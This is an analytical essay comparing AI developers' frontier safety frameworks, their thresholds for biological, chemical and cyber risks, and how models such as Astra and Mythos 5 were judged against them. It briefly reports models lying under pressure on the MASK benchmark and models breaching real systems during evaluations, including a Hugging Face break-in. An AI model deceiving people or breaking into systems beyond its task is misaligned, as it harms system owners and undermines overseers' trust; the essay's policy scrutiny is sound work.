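Mowshowitz asked what higher number would have put an Anthropic model over its threshold. Some other developers have published numbers. In 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, promised to deploy a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. NVIDIA gives each hazard a risk score from 1 to 64. Microsoft, Amazon and the Emirati company G42 use capability categories much like those of OpenAI and Google. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, has no capability thresholds and lists harms that depend largely on how customers use its products.

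### xAI's two limits

xAI is now part of SpaceX, and Peers, in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, gives the unit's name as SpaceXAI. It set two numerical limits in the Risk Management Framework that xAI (2025) published in August 2025. It kept both in December, when xAI rewrote the document to comply with California's law.

The first limit was an answer rate of less than 1 in 20 on restricted queries. xAI measured this with an internal set of harmless and restricted questions built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The threat model behind the limit is fairly detailed. xAI describes an attacker who plans an attack, finds a design for the agent, builds it, tests it and uses the results to improve it. xAI worked with outside experts to identify the steps where its models should not give substantial help, such as getting around controls on supplies or growing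 dangerous viruses in the laboratory. Filters check users' conversations for these topics and block the answers.

This limit applies to how well the safeguards work, not to what the model can do. xAI also listed tests of the model's abilities, including one on practical virology skills, but set no limits on those scores.

The second limit, for loss of control, required a model to have a dishonesty rate below 50 per cent on MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. Here xAI offered almost no threat model. It called the exact scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify" and said only that traits such as deception may increase the overall risk. It didn't explain why it chose 50 per cent. The limit was also lenient, since models lied in 20 to 60 per cent of the pressured scenarios, according to *The MASK Benchmark*,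 a summary of the research behind the test.

### Just above and just below 1 in 20

Suppose, with invented numbers, that xAI asks two models the same 1,000 restricted questions. Model A answers 49 of them and model B answers 51, so xAI can deploy A but not B. But if a model's true answer rate is 5 per cent, its score will typically vary by about seven questions from one set of 1,000 to another, so a new set could easily reverse the result.

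The scores alone also don't determine an attacker's chance of success, which depends on how many answers the attacker needs and how many tries they get. If refusals are random and the attacker needs only one answer, rewording the question 14 times gives a 50.5 per cent chance of getting it from model A (1 − 0.951¹⁴) and a 51.9 per cent chance from model B (1 − 0.949¹⁴). If the attacker needs ten different answers and has one try at each, the chance of getting them all is below one in a trillion with either model.

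Real refusals aren't random, which makes the scores even harder to interpret. Model A's 49 answers might all be about getting around supply controls. If that is the step that stops most attackers, A could be more dangerous than B despite passing. B might also be a weak model whose 51 answers are mostly wrong. The scores show only that A declined two more questions on this list than B did.

### The case for and against numerical lines

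Numerical limits make it easier to catch a developer that exceeds them. A week after xAI published its August framework, it announced the release of Grok Code Fast 1, whose model card reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent. The forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that this was over the framework's limit. Google would be much harder to catch this way, because its thresholds depend on the word "severe".

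xAI argued that the model had weaker dual-use capabilities than Grok 4, and that the MASK result was not a serious concern because the model was meant for coding and not for general use. The post questions what threat model would exempt coding agents. A coding agent can act on computers directly, so if dishonesty contributes to loss of control, it should matter at least as much in an agent as in a chatbot. But xAI had never published a pathway from dishonesty to harm, so outsiders had no good way to judge whether the exception was reasonable. The December framework allowed more exceptions of this kind, saying that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark.

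Outside researchers can run MASK, which is public, but they can't repeat xAI's test of restricted queries because xAI hasn't published the questions. xAI has a good reason to withhold them, since other developers could train their models to refuse those exact questions without getting better at refusing other restricted queries.

Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the scores no longer distinguish between them. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has the same title as OpenAI's compliance framework, therefore uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70 per cent, so Microsoft has to keep replacing them. A developer that writes a particular score into its framework has to keep changing that score or accept that it will eventually mean little.

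The most serious objection to stating a threat as a score is that the score may not reflect the harm a model could do. Muse Spark 1.1, for example, did far better on capture-the-flag challenges than in full attacks.

The coding company Magic has tried to quantify the harm itself. METR groups Magic with xAI because both rely heavily on benchmarks, but the cybersecurity threshold METR quotes is about the cost of an attack. A model reaches it if, for example, it makes finding new zero-day vulnerabilities or breaking critical infrastructure at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert. Magic also gives an example that specifies the actor, resources and outcome, in which a talented computer science undergraduate spends three months and $1 million on computing and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

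Magic's numbers are tied much more directly to harm than xAI's, but they are much harder to check. To apply the tenfold test, someone has to estimate what an attack costs without the model, and nobody can test one on a real power grid. Magic calls its levels illustrative, and promised to develop detailed tests before deploying frontier coding models. The Frontier Model Forum notes that AI developers that put numbers on risk often have to rely on expert opinion.

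A benchmark is easier to defend as a first filter, because it doesn't have to measure the harm accurately as long as models below the threshold are too weak to cause it. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers whose models are well behind the frontier, uses a threshold of general ability in this way. A developer needs only low-cost tests until a model reaches the threshold, and then has to test more thoroughly for specific dangers.

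### Lists borrowed from Google and the EU

xAI no longer publishes either of its limits. The framework that xAI (2026) adopted on 30 June says the company considers "risk tiers" for each kind of risk and allows a safety margin, but doesn't say what the tiers are. It also leaves out the list of steps in making a biological weapon. Shortly afterwards, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticised the updated frameworks of xAI and four other developers for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds.

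xAI has replaced the limits with four risk domains: CBRN weapons, offensive cybersecurity, loss of control and harmful manipulation. These are the four systemic risks specified in the EU's Code of Practice, which xAI cites as its source. Some of the definitions match Google's almost word for word. For example, both companies describe CBRN risk as models "assisting in the development, preparation, and/or execution" of a threat. But xAI did not adopt Google's capability levels. xAI says it has developed scenarios that set out the causes, harms and mitigations for the most significant risks, but the framework doesn't include them.

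A developer can reasonably borrow a list, because doing so lets it benefit from other people's threat modelling and makes it easier for outsiders to compare companies. But a borrowed list may not reflect the developer's own products. For example, xAI offers Grok on the social network X, where manipulation could be a particular concern, yet manipulation is the only one of the four domains without its own section on how xAI addresses it.

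Changes in the law have influenced Microsoft's list too. In February 2026 it added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its tracked capabilities, in an update that followed the EU Code and the laws in California and New York. It has not yet set thresholds for either. For its other three categories (CBRN weapons, offensive cyberoperations and advanced autonomy), it has four levels, and requires further review and safeguards before releasing a model rated high or critical. The levels for autonomy are partly based on how long the same work would take a person:

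| Level | What the model can do on its own |
|---|---|
| Low | A few basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person less than an hour |
| Medium | More complex tasks, including software tasks worth a few hours of labour, but with human help when complex errors arise |
| High | A range of general tasks worth multiple days of labour, or the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level |
| Critical | All of AI research and development, at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

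Human working time is a practical unit, because testers can time people on the same tasks and add longer ones as models improve. But the levels don't include an actor or a harmful outcome. A model that could do three days of varied office work unaided might be rated high, and Microsoft doesn't explain how such a model would threaten national security or public safety. The company says it models specific scenarios, actors and technical bottlenecks for each capability, but it doesn't publish those threat models in the framework.

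Amazon has only one threshold for each of its three categories, and describes the actor more clearly. Its cyber threshold requires that a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of the subject, could use the model to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. For CBRN weapons, the model must enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" one. A model that raised a non-expert's chance of success from almost nothing to one in five would be extremely dangerous, but Amazon could argue that it had not crossed the threshold because success was still not reliable.

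G42's cyber threshold is broader than Amazon's because it covers automating powerful attacks on "unsecured or secured targets" that could cause critical damage. A model that could break into a poorly defended waterworks by exploiting a well-known flaw might reach G42's threshold but not Amazon's.

Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks could also allow risk creep. Microsoft may consider how much a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon compares its models with "other publicly available research or tools" and gives internet search as an example, but doesn't say whether rival AI models count.

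### NVIDIA's composite score

NVIDIA combines several factors into a score instead of setting capability thresholds. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage method. NVIDIA was not developing frontier models at the time.

In the first stage, NVIDIA rates a model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy, and the highest rating counts. For example, retail use scores 1, healthcare 3 and defence 4. A model with a wide variety of undefined capabilities scores 5, so every frontier model does. A model that scores 5 needs a detailed risk assessment and the approval of an independent committee. NVIDIA can lower a 5 to a 4 by technically restricting the model to conditions in which it has been evaluated. A model that scores 4 needs only a business unit leader's approval.

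The detailed assessment scores each hazard with a formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4, and each of the other factors is 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher values for hazards that last longer, begin faster or are harder to detect or predict. Scores can range from 1 to 64. In NVIDIA's example, a model that could spread disinformation scores 49, and blocking toxic prompts, limiting how fast people can use the model and adding hidden watermarks bring this down to 5. The starting figure can only be illustrative, because the permitted values can produce 48 but not 49.

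A more serious problem is that the formula doesn't include the number of people harmed. Severity is only duration plus speed of onset. If a model created a very low probability of a pandemic, the hazard could score no more than 16 (1 × 4 × 4), however many people would die. A software agent that often deleted customers' files without warning could score 40, even if the customers noticed immediately. That score is 4 for frequency, times 4 for a permanent and instantaneous loss, times 2.5 for a fault that is easy to detect but random.

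Simkin and colleagues think the score of an individual risk gives little insight by itself, and that it is more useful to compare risks across models and decide which safeguards to apply. The formula may work well enough for those purposes, since engineers can see which factor a safeguard is supposed to reduce. It is much less suitable for identifying catastrophic risks, which are often improbable and matter mainly because of their scale.

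NVIDIA lists four hazards for frontier models: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, persuasion and manipulation, and discrimination at scale. It illustrates each with a short example but doesn't describe the steps that would lead to harm.

### Harms that depend on the customer

Cohere's framework, like NVIDIA's, covers harms well short of catastrophe. METR's comparison lists malicious uses, such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harmful outputs, such as insecure code or results that lead to illegal discrimination. The damage from these outputs depends heavily on the customer. Insecure code may do little harm in a prototype that nobody else can access, but could be disastrous in a bank's payment system. A threshold based only on the model's coding ability would treat both cases the same.

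This is a sensible way for a company that sells to businesses to think about everyday risks, but it works less well for dangers from outside the customer relationship. A thief who stole a model that could help make a biological weapon could misuse it even if every paying customer had used it to summarise contracts. METR's list for Cohere includes neither weapons of mass destruction nor loss of control.

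The framework of the South Korean company Naver covers loss of control and misuse such as making biochemical weapons. METR found that it includes conditions for halting a deployment but no capability thresholds.

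## Biological and chemical weapons: one harm in several wordings

Most developers' thresholds for biological weapons are variations on one idea. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety thresholds describes it as a model's ability to significantly help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have. Because the thresholds vary, a model can cross one company's but not another's.

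### Six thresholds in five parts

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have two thresholds for these weapons.

| Threshold | Actor | Obstacle | What the AI adds | Outcome | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Not stated | Significant help to create or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Not stated |
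| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Shortage of world-leading specialists | A substitute for one of those specialists | Harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Not stated | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | A known biological or chemical threat | Tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or the model itself | Not stated | Enables the expert to develop the threat, or does all the work without people | A highly dangerous novel threat or, if the model works alone, any regulated or novel biological one | Not stated |
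| Google, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | Not stated | Uplift | Material risk of attacks that do significant but not severe harm | No generative AI |
| Google, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Not stated | Uplift in reference scenarios | Extra expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |

Only Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons specifies what stops an attacker, which makes it easier to see what a test should measure. Anthropic can compare a team that has the model with a team that has a top specialist. For the other five thresholds, testers have to work out the obstacle themselves, though OpenAI gives a hint by mentioning access to expert knowledge and help with laboratory work in its definition of the category.

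Google's two levels also cover radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has dropped these from its policy, and OpenAI treats them as a Research Category.

### Novices, experts and the people in between

Anthropic and OpenAI both pair less skilled actors with known weapons and more skilled actors with novel ones, much as Meta does in its list of outcomes. OpenAI expects a model at its High threshold to make terrorist attacks with known agents more likely and more frequent. At its Critical threshold, it worries that a new agent as severe as those in the US Centers for Disease Control's top category could kill millions of people before society had any good defence.

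Google classifies actors by their resources instead of their skill, so its levels can cover different actors than OpenAI's High threshold does. A trained virologist with no money or laboratory is not a novice by OpenAI's definition, but is a low-resourced actor by Google's. A rich cult whose members have only basic science degrees would count under OpenAI's threshold, but might have too much money to count under Google's levels.

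Neither of OpenAI's two thresholds covers a model that helps experts with known weapons. OpenAI's 2023 framework had a Medium level for this, which the company has since removed. In 2023 a model also reached High if it enabled an expert to develop any novel threat. Since 2025 the threat has had to be "highly dangerous", and the model then reaches Critical instead of High. A model that helped an expert develop a new agent that could kill 3,000 people might reach neither threshold, even though that many deaths would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI's compliance framework puts a model that "lowers barriers to experts" in the lowest of its three tiers.

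The amount of help is vague for novices too. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High threshold could mean enabling one in 10,000 novices to create a threat, or all of them. OpenAI's compliance framework gives examples of what a model at this level provides, such as information similar to a conversation with an expert and good enough for successful troubleshooting. These examples describe the quality of the advice, not how many people would succeed because of it.

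Anthropic's threshold for known weapons has become less specific. In the 2025 wording, which the Frontier Model Forum reproduces, a model crossed it by significantly assisting people in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" a weapon. The current wording is "create/obtain and deploy". Read literally, the current wording requires help with both getting a weapon and using it, whereas help with any one of the listed stages was enough before. The old version also specified that the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start.

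In early 2025, Google's level referred to a "low-resourced actor" and a "mass casualty event". The current level also includes actors with medium resources, so it covers more people. It now describes the harm as "severe scale", which is even less definite than "mass casualty".

### Which year's tools

OpenAI's High baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, which include GPT-4. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 4 per cent chance of success with the tools of 2021, 6 per cent with the AI models of 2023 and 12 per cent with a new model. The uplift is 8 percentage points against OpenAI's baseline and 6 against Anthropic's. The difference is fairly small and doesn't grow with each new model, since both baselines are fixed.

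Google's baseline excludes generative AI but isn't tied to a year. If laboratory equipment became much cheaper, attackers would become more capable even without AI, and Google could include that change in its baseline. OpenAI's baseline would still be limited to the tools available in 2021.

A missing baseline could be a bigger problem than an early or late one. Anthropic used to measure a model's help with known weapons against the online resources available in 2023, but its current threshold omits that baseline. In principle, Anthropic could now compare a new model with whatever is already on the market, which would let risk rise gradually. For now this makes little difference, because Anthropic already treats its most capable models as having crossed the threshold.

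### How Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons first covered help to state weapons programmes, in March 2025. A model crossed it if it could "substantially uplift" a moderately resourced programme with its own experts, for instance by designing new weapons or greatly speeding up existing work. By version 3.1 of the framework, in April 2026, the threshold covered any model that could "significantly help threat actors" create or obtain weapons capable of damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, and deploy them. Moderately resourced teams backed by experts were now only an example of such actors.

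Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026, replaced this with a model that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Using the model, a well-resourced team could do all the work, from designing an agent to deploying it, for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic explains the terms in four footnotes:

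- The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes.
- The "small number" of specialists could be in the hundreds.
- "Otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023.
- The weapons could cause events comparable to or worse than COVID-19.

Some of these changes lower the threshold, so that a less capable model can cross it or a less destructive weapon counts, while others raise it.

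| Part | Version 3.1 | Version 3.3 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Any threat actor, such as a moderately resourced team with experts | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | Mixed |
| Obstacle | Not stated | Shortage of specialists | Looser |
| What the AI adds | Significant help | A substitute for a specialist, from design to deployment | Looser |
| Outcome | Damage far beyond COVID-19 | Harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Tighter |
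| Baseline | Not stated | Best AI models of 2023 | Tighter, if Anthropic would otherwise have used newer models |

A richer team needs less help, so it could succeed with a weaker model. But a team that already employs a world-leading specialist doesn't need a substitute, and the new threshold no longer clearly covers a model that only makes such a team faster, which was much of what the 2025 version was about. Anthropic still worries about this kind of help. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and warns that frontier models could accelerate them.

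In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published two days after the change, Anthropic called it "a clarification of the intent" of the old threshold. It argued that its reasons for placing earlier models below the old threshold would also apply to the new one. Mowshowitz disagrees in *Claude Opus 4.8*. He calls the new threshold "strictly harder" to cross and the change a weakening, and notes that Anthropic called it a revision in the policy's changelog. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also concludes that the change raises the threshold.

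The critics are right that this is more than a clarification, but the new threshold is not "strictly harder" to cross. A model that could replace a specialist in making a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but not the old one, which required much greater damage. Still, the loosening probably matters more in practice, because a model is likely to help experts significantly well before it can replace the best of them.

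Anthropic's argument about earlier models shows only that the change did not reverse any past decision. The two wordings could still lead to different decisions about later models.

Mowshowitz also objects that the new wording treats a shortage of specialists as the only barrier that counts. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his later review of the company's August report, he accepts that replacing specialists is a reasonable primary scenario but worries about considering only that one. A model might help a team find its mistakes sooner or try more ideas without doing any specialist's job.

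### One trial and seven answers

Suppose a developer runs a large trial using harmless projects that experts consider as difficult as making a weapon. In the first part, people with basic science degrees attempt a project that stands in for a known weapon. They succeed 1 per cent of the time, with or without the model.

In the second part, well-funded teams of recent PhDs attempt a project that stands in for developing a new weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Without the model, they succeed 10 per cent of the time, whether or not they have the AI tools of 2023. Their success rate rises to 30 per cent with the model, or 70 per cent with a world-leading specialist instead.

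| Wording | Does the model cross it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | No | People with basic backgrounds gain nothing |
| Anthropic, novel weapons, version 3.1 | Probably | Tripling a team's chance of success is significant help |
| Anthropic, novel weapons, version 3.3 | No | The model is much less useful than a specialist |
| OpenAI, High | No | Novices gain nothing |
| OpenAI, Critical | Probably | Some experts develop a highly dangerous threat who would otherwise have failed |
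| Google, tracked level | Unclear | The teams may have too many resources, and the trial did not cover less severe attacks |
| Google, critical level | Unclear | The harm is large enough, but the teams may have too many resources |

Suppose that one such team tried every 50 years and that a successful attack killed 5 million people. The extra 20 percentage points would then mean 20,000 more expected deaths a year (0.02 × 0.20 × 5,000,000), which would be severe on almost any reading. Whether the increase meets Google's critical level therefore depends on whether a team with millions of dollars has "medium" resources, a term Google doesn't define.

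The two Anthropic wordings can also give the opposite results. If the model raised the teams' success rate to 70 per cent, matching the specialist, and the weapon were only about as harmful as COVID-19, the model would cross the version 3.3 threshold but not the version 3.1 threshold.

In the trial, the model probably reaches OpenAI's Critical level without reaching High, which is odd because OpenAI presents the two as successive levels. The levels describe different people doing different things. A model could help experts and be useless to novices if applying its advice required training.

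### The first activations, in 2025

Anthropic was the first of the two companies to act on its threshold. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for known weapons. It had run tests that included trials with human participants and attacks by expert testers. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in TIME that the model had done better than earlier ones at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons (Perrigo, 2025).

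Anthropic could no longer show, as its policy required, that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, though it did not claim that the model had definitely crossed it.

The safeguards included classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests and answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on chats with Anthropic's contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report. A correct decision about the threshold therefore did not ensure that the protections applied to everyone using the models.

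In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach High, and that they might help people with minimal expertise recreate known threats. It considered the need for access to laboratories and sensitive materials a barrier, but not an absolute one. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in this category. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in the way the threshold describes. OpenAI's compliance framework now describes this as a general practice, saying the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out.

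Both companies thus activated safeguards under uncertainty, which is sensible when a mistake could do so much harm. But their decisions are only weak evidence of what the models could do, because a model that could really guide a novice would have received the same safeguards as one that merely passed every available test.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the new wording

Anthropic has since become more confident that its models meet the threshold for known weapons. In June 2026 it wrote that it was difficult to be sure whether Claude Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold, but it treated the model as having done so. It judged outright that a later model, Mythos 5.1, had the capability.

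Anthropic has not found that any model meets the threshold for novel weapons. The first real test of the new wording came two weeks after the change, with Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 could not replace most kinds of world-class expertise because the model was too weak at generating open-ended ideas and recovering from critical errors. But it thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success.

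That is close to the old definition of significantly helping threat actors. Mythos 5 probably provides enough help to meet the old threshold, so whether it would have crossed it depends on whether the weapons could do damage far beyond COVID-19.

The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might meet even the new threshold came from an exercise in plant biology. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using AI, had access to Mythos 5 and 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams produced better and more feasible plans than any of the specialist teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

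Anthropic took the result to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The exercise fits the new threshold well because it compares people with the relevant expertise to people without it. But with only six teams, chance could hide a moderate advantage, and without unaided teams, the exercise can't show how large the specialists' lead would normally have been. It also tested only the design of a plan, which is part of what the threshold covers.

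Anthropic added protections anyway. It released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and planned to give vetted users access to the biological capabilities through Mythos 5. Anthropic promises similar protections in its policy for a model that does cross the threshold. Mowshowitz expects developers to take precautions with an obviously risky model even if it is technically below a threshold, but also to find a way around a threshold when a model that crosses it seems harmless.

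The finding may have mattered more for security. Anthropic admitted that a highly sophisticated state actor could have "a significant chance" of getting the model's biological capabilities without safeguards if it made a determined attempt, for instance by stealing the weights. For a model above the threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument against this possibility. Anthropic did not think such actors were prioritising an attempt, and rated the overall risk of catastrophe from novel weapons as low, though higher than for any previous model.

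The forum post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic was making important decisions in a grey area between its two thresholds. It proposes warning levels in between, based on how much a model reduces the bottlenecks attackers face. Such a level could have covered Mythos 5's help to expert teams without requiring Anthropic to decide whether the model could replace a specialist.

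Anthropic judges that its later models also fall below the threshold for novel weapons. It reached this conclusion for Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and kept the same biological safeguards on the public version. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, agrees that Mythos 5.1 is probably below the threshold. But it criticises Anthropic for relying on possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons, and for not asking outsiders to check its conclusion. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 does not reach the threshold either.

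OpenAI had not placed any model at Critical for biological and chemical weapons by September 2026, when Astra became its first model to reach Critical in any category. Google reports its findings separately for each model, and its framework doesn't record which models have reached its CBRN levels.

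## Cyberattacks: how thresholds are worded and what happened when a model reached one

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks describes what a model can do, Google's threshold describes the harm that would follow, and Anthropic's scaling policy has no cyber threshold. Of the three companies, only OpenAI has publicly applied its highest cyber level to a model, designating Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026.

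### Ability, effect or harm

| Threshold | What a model must do to reach it | What the wording describes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | An effect on attackers, with two abilities as examples |
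| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal | An ability |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks to cause extra expected harm "at severe scale" | A harm |

A hardened system is one that its makers or owners have set up to resist attack. Under OpenAI's thresholds, a model that can run whole attacks against "reasonably hardened" targets is High, and one that can plan and run novel attacks against "hardened" targets is Critical. OpenAI doesn't define either term.

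OpenAI considers attacks that use unknown flaws, or new methods of controlling compromised machines, generally the most serious because they are unpredictable and scarce. It links the Critical level to a catastrophe caused by "unilateral actors" who hack military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

An ability is easier to test than a harm, but how well a target is defended has little to do with how much damage an attack on it would cause. Browsers are among the best-defended software in the world, whereas a small waterworks may be poorly defended and supply a whole town. OpenAI can reasonably assume that a model able to break into a browser could also break into the waterworks, but not the reverse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is useless against hardened systems but lets a gang shut down 2,000 badly protected factories, at a cost of $100 million each.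 The total of $200 billion would be severe harm by OpenAI's definition, but the model would not be Critical. It might be High, because the gang could now attack on a scale that used to be impossible.

Google's wording would cover the factories, as long as the gang could not have done the same without generative AI. Meta also words its cyber outcomes as harms, so, as with Google's CBRN level, testing alone can't show whether a model has reached the threshold.

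### Anthropic's missing threshold

None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy is about cyberattacks. Version 2.2, from 2025, listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate, on the grounds that neither the right threshold nor the right safeguards were clear yet. Version 3.0 removed that listing. Anthropic's very high bar for catastrophic risk may be part of the reason, because few cyberattacks would destabilise global systems, but the company has not said so.

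Anthropic can still restrict a model based on the results of the hacking tests in its system cards, but its policy does not specify a level of hacking ability that would require it to do so.

The omission has mattered more since the summer of 2026. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI comes closest to covering such breaches, but it depends on how people use a system and may not cover a model under test.

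### Matching Astra to the words

OpenAI's models moved from High to Critical within a year. In December 2025, the company was already planning as though new models could pose a High risk, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out a Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before from a few days of evaluations and expert opinion (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It made the designation firm 25 days later.

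A model is Critical if it meets either of the threshold's two conditions. OpenAI quoted both in its announcement but didn't say which one Astra had met. Its plain-language summary follows the first condition but is worded more loosely. OpenAI replaced "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step" and dropped "of all severity levels".

The most relevant evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes two tests on real, widely used software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. In the first test, Astra produced a working attack on a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser build they had tested lacked some of the protections in the public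 release, and asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In the second test, Astra took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Both attacks relied on previously unknown flaws.

The security firm Irregular also tested Astra, which found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but solved none of the seven hardest. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

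| Words in the threshold | Evidence | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| "functional zero-day exploits" | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system | Good |
| "of all severity levels" | Some of the flaws were severe, but OpenAI doesn't discuss the phrase | Unclear |
| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Two hardened targets in OpenAI's tests, none that were fully hardened in Irregular's | Partial |
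| "without human intervention" | Experts gave no technical help, but told Astra to redo the browser attack | Good |
| Novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Astra completed nine of Irregular's ten long attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59 per cent | Unclear, because the results don't show how novel the attacks were or how hardened the targets |

The benchmark scores are limited evidence of whether Astra met the threshold, which concerns unknown flaws. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but that benchmark measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also thinks the score may be inflated because Astra had probably seen some of the older flaws in training, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody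 had reported, which is better evidence of whether it met the threshold than either score.

OpenAI and Irregular may not really disagree. They used different targets. Astra could search the web in OpenAI's expert tests, while Irregular worked without public internet access. They may also mean different things by "hardened". But the threshold isn't worded precisely enough to decide between them, or to determine whether two targets, or five, count as "many".

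OpenAI could therefore tell from the wording what to test, but not how much evidence would be enough. The framework leaves that to "holistic judgment", and OpenAI judged cautiously both times. A developer that wanted to avoid the designation could have cited Irregular's results and kept the same model at High.

OpenAI's caution is some evidence that developers won't always find a reason to stay below a threshold. By 1 September, though, crossing this one had much less downside for OpenAI, because it declared in the same announcement that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

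### From a halt to a release

The framework tells OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. What OpenAI did was more gradual.

| Date in 2026 | Action |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to all of its uses as an agent |
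| 18 August | Kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and announced that it would change the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

The two-week pause was a response to the break-in rather than to the threshold. OpenAI then continued with smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, but not that it would halt development.

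OpenAI has two possible defences. The first is that until 1 September it had concluded only that Astra might be Critical. But the framework also calls for extra safeguards during development for any model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, which weakens this defence. The second is that the duty to halt ends once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, which it may have done for each kind of work before allowing that work to resume. This is hard to check because OpenAI does not appear to have published example safeguards for the Critical standard, as it did for High in an appendix to the framework. In 2025 OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it designated and released Astra under the old text.

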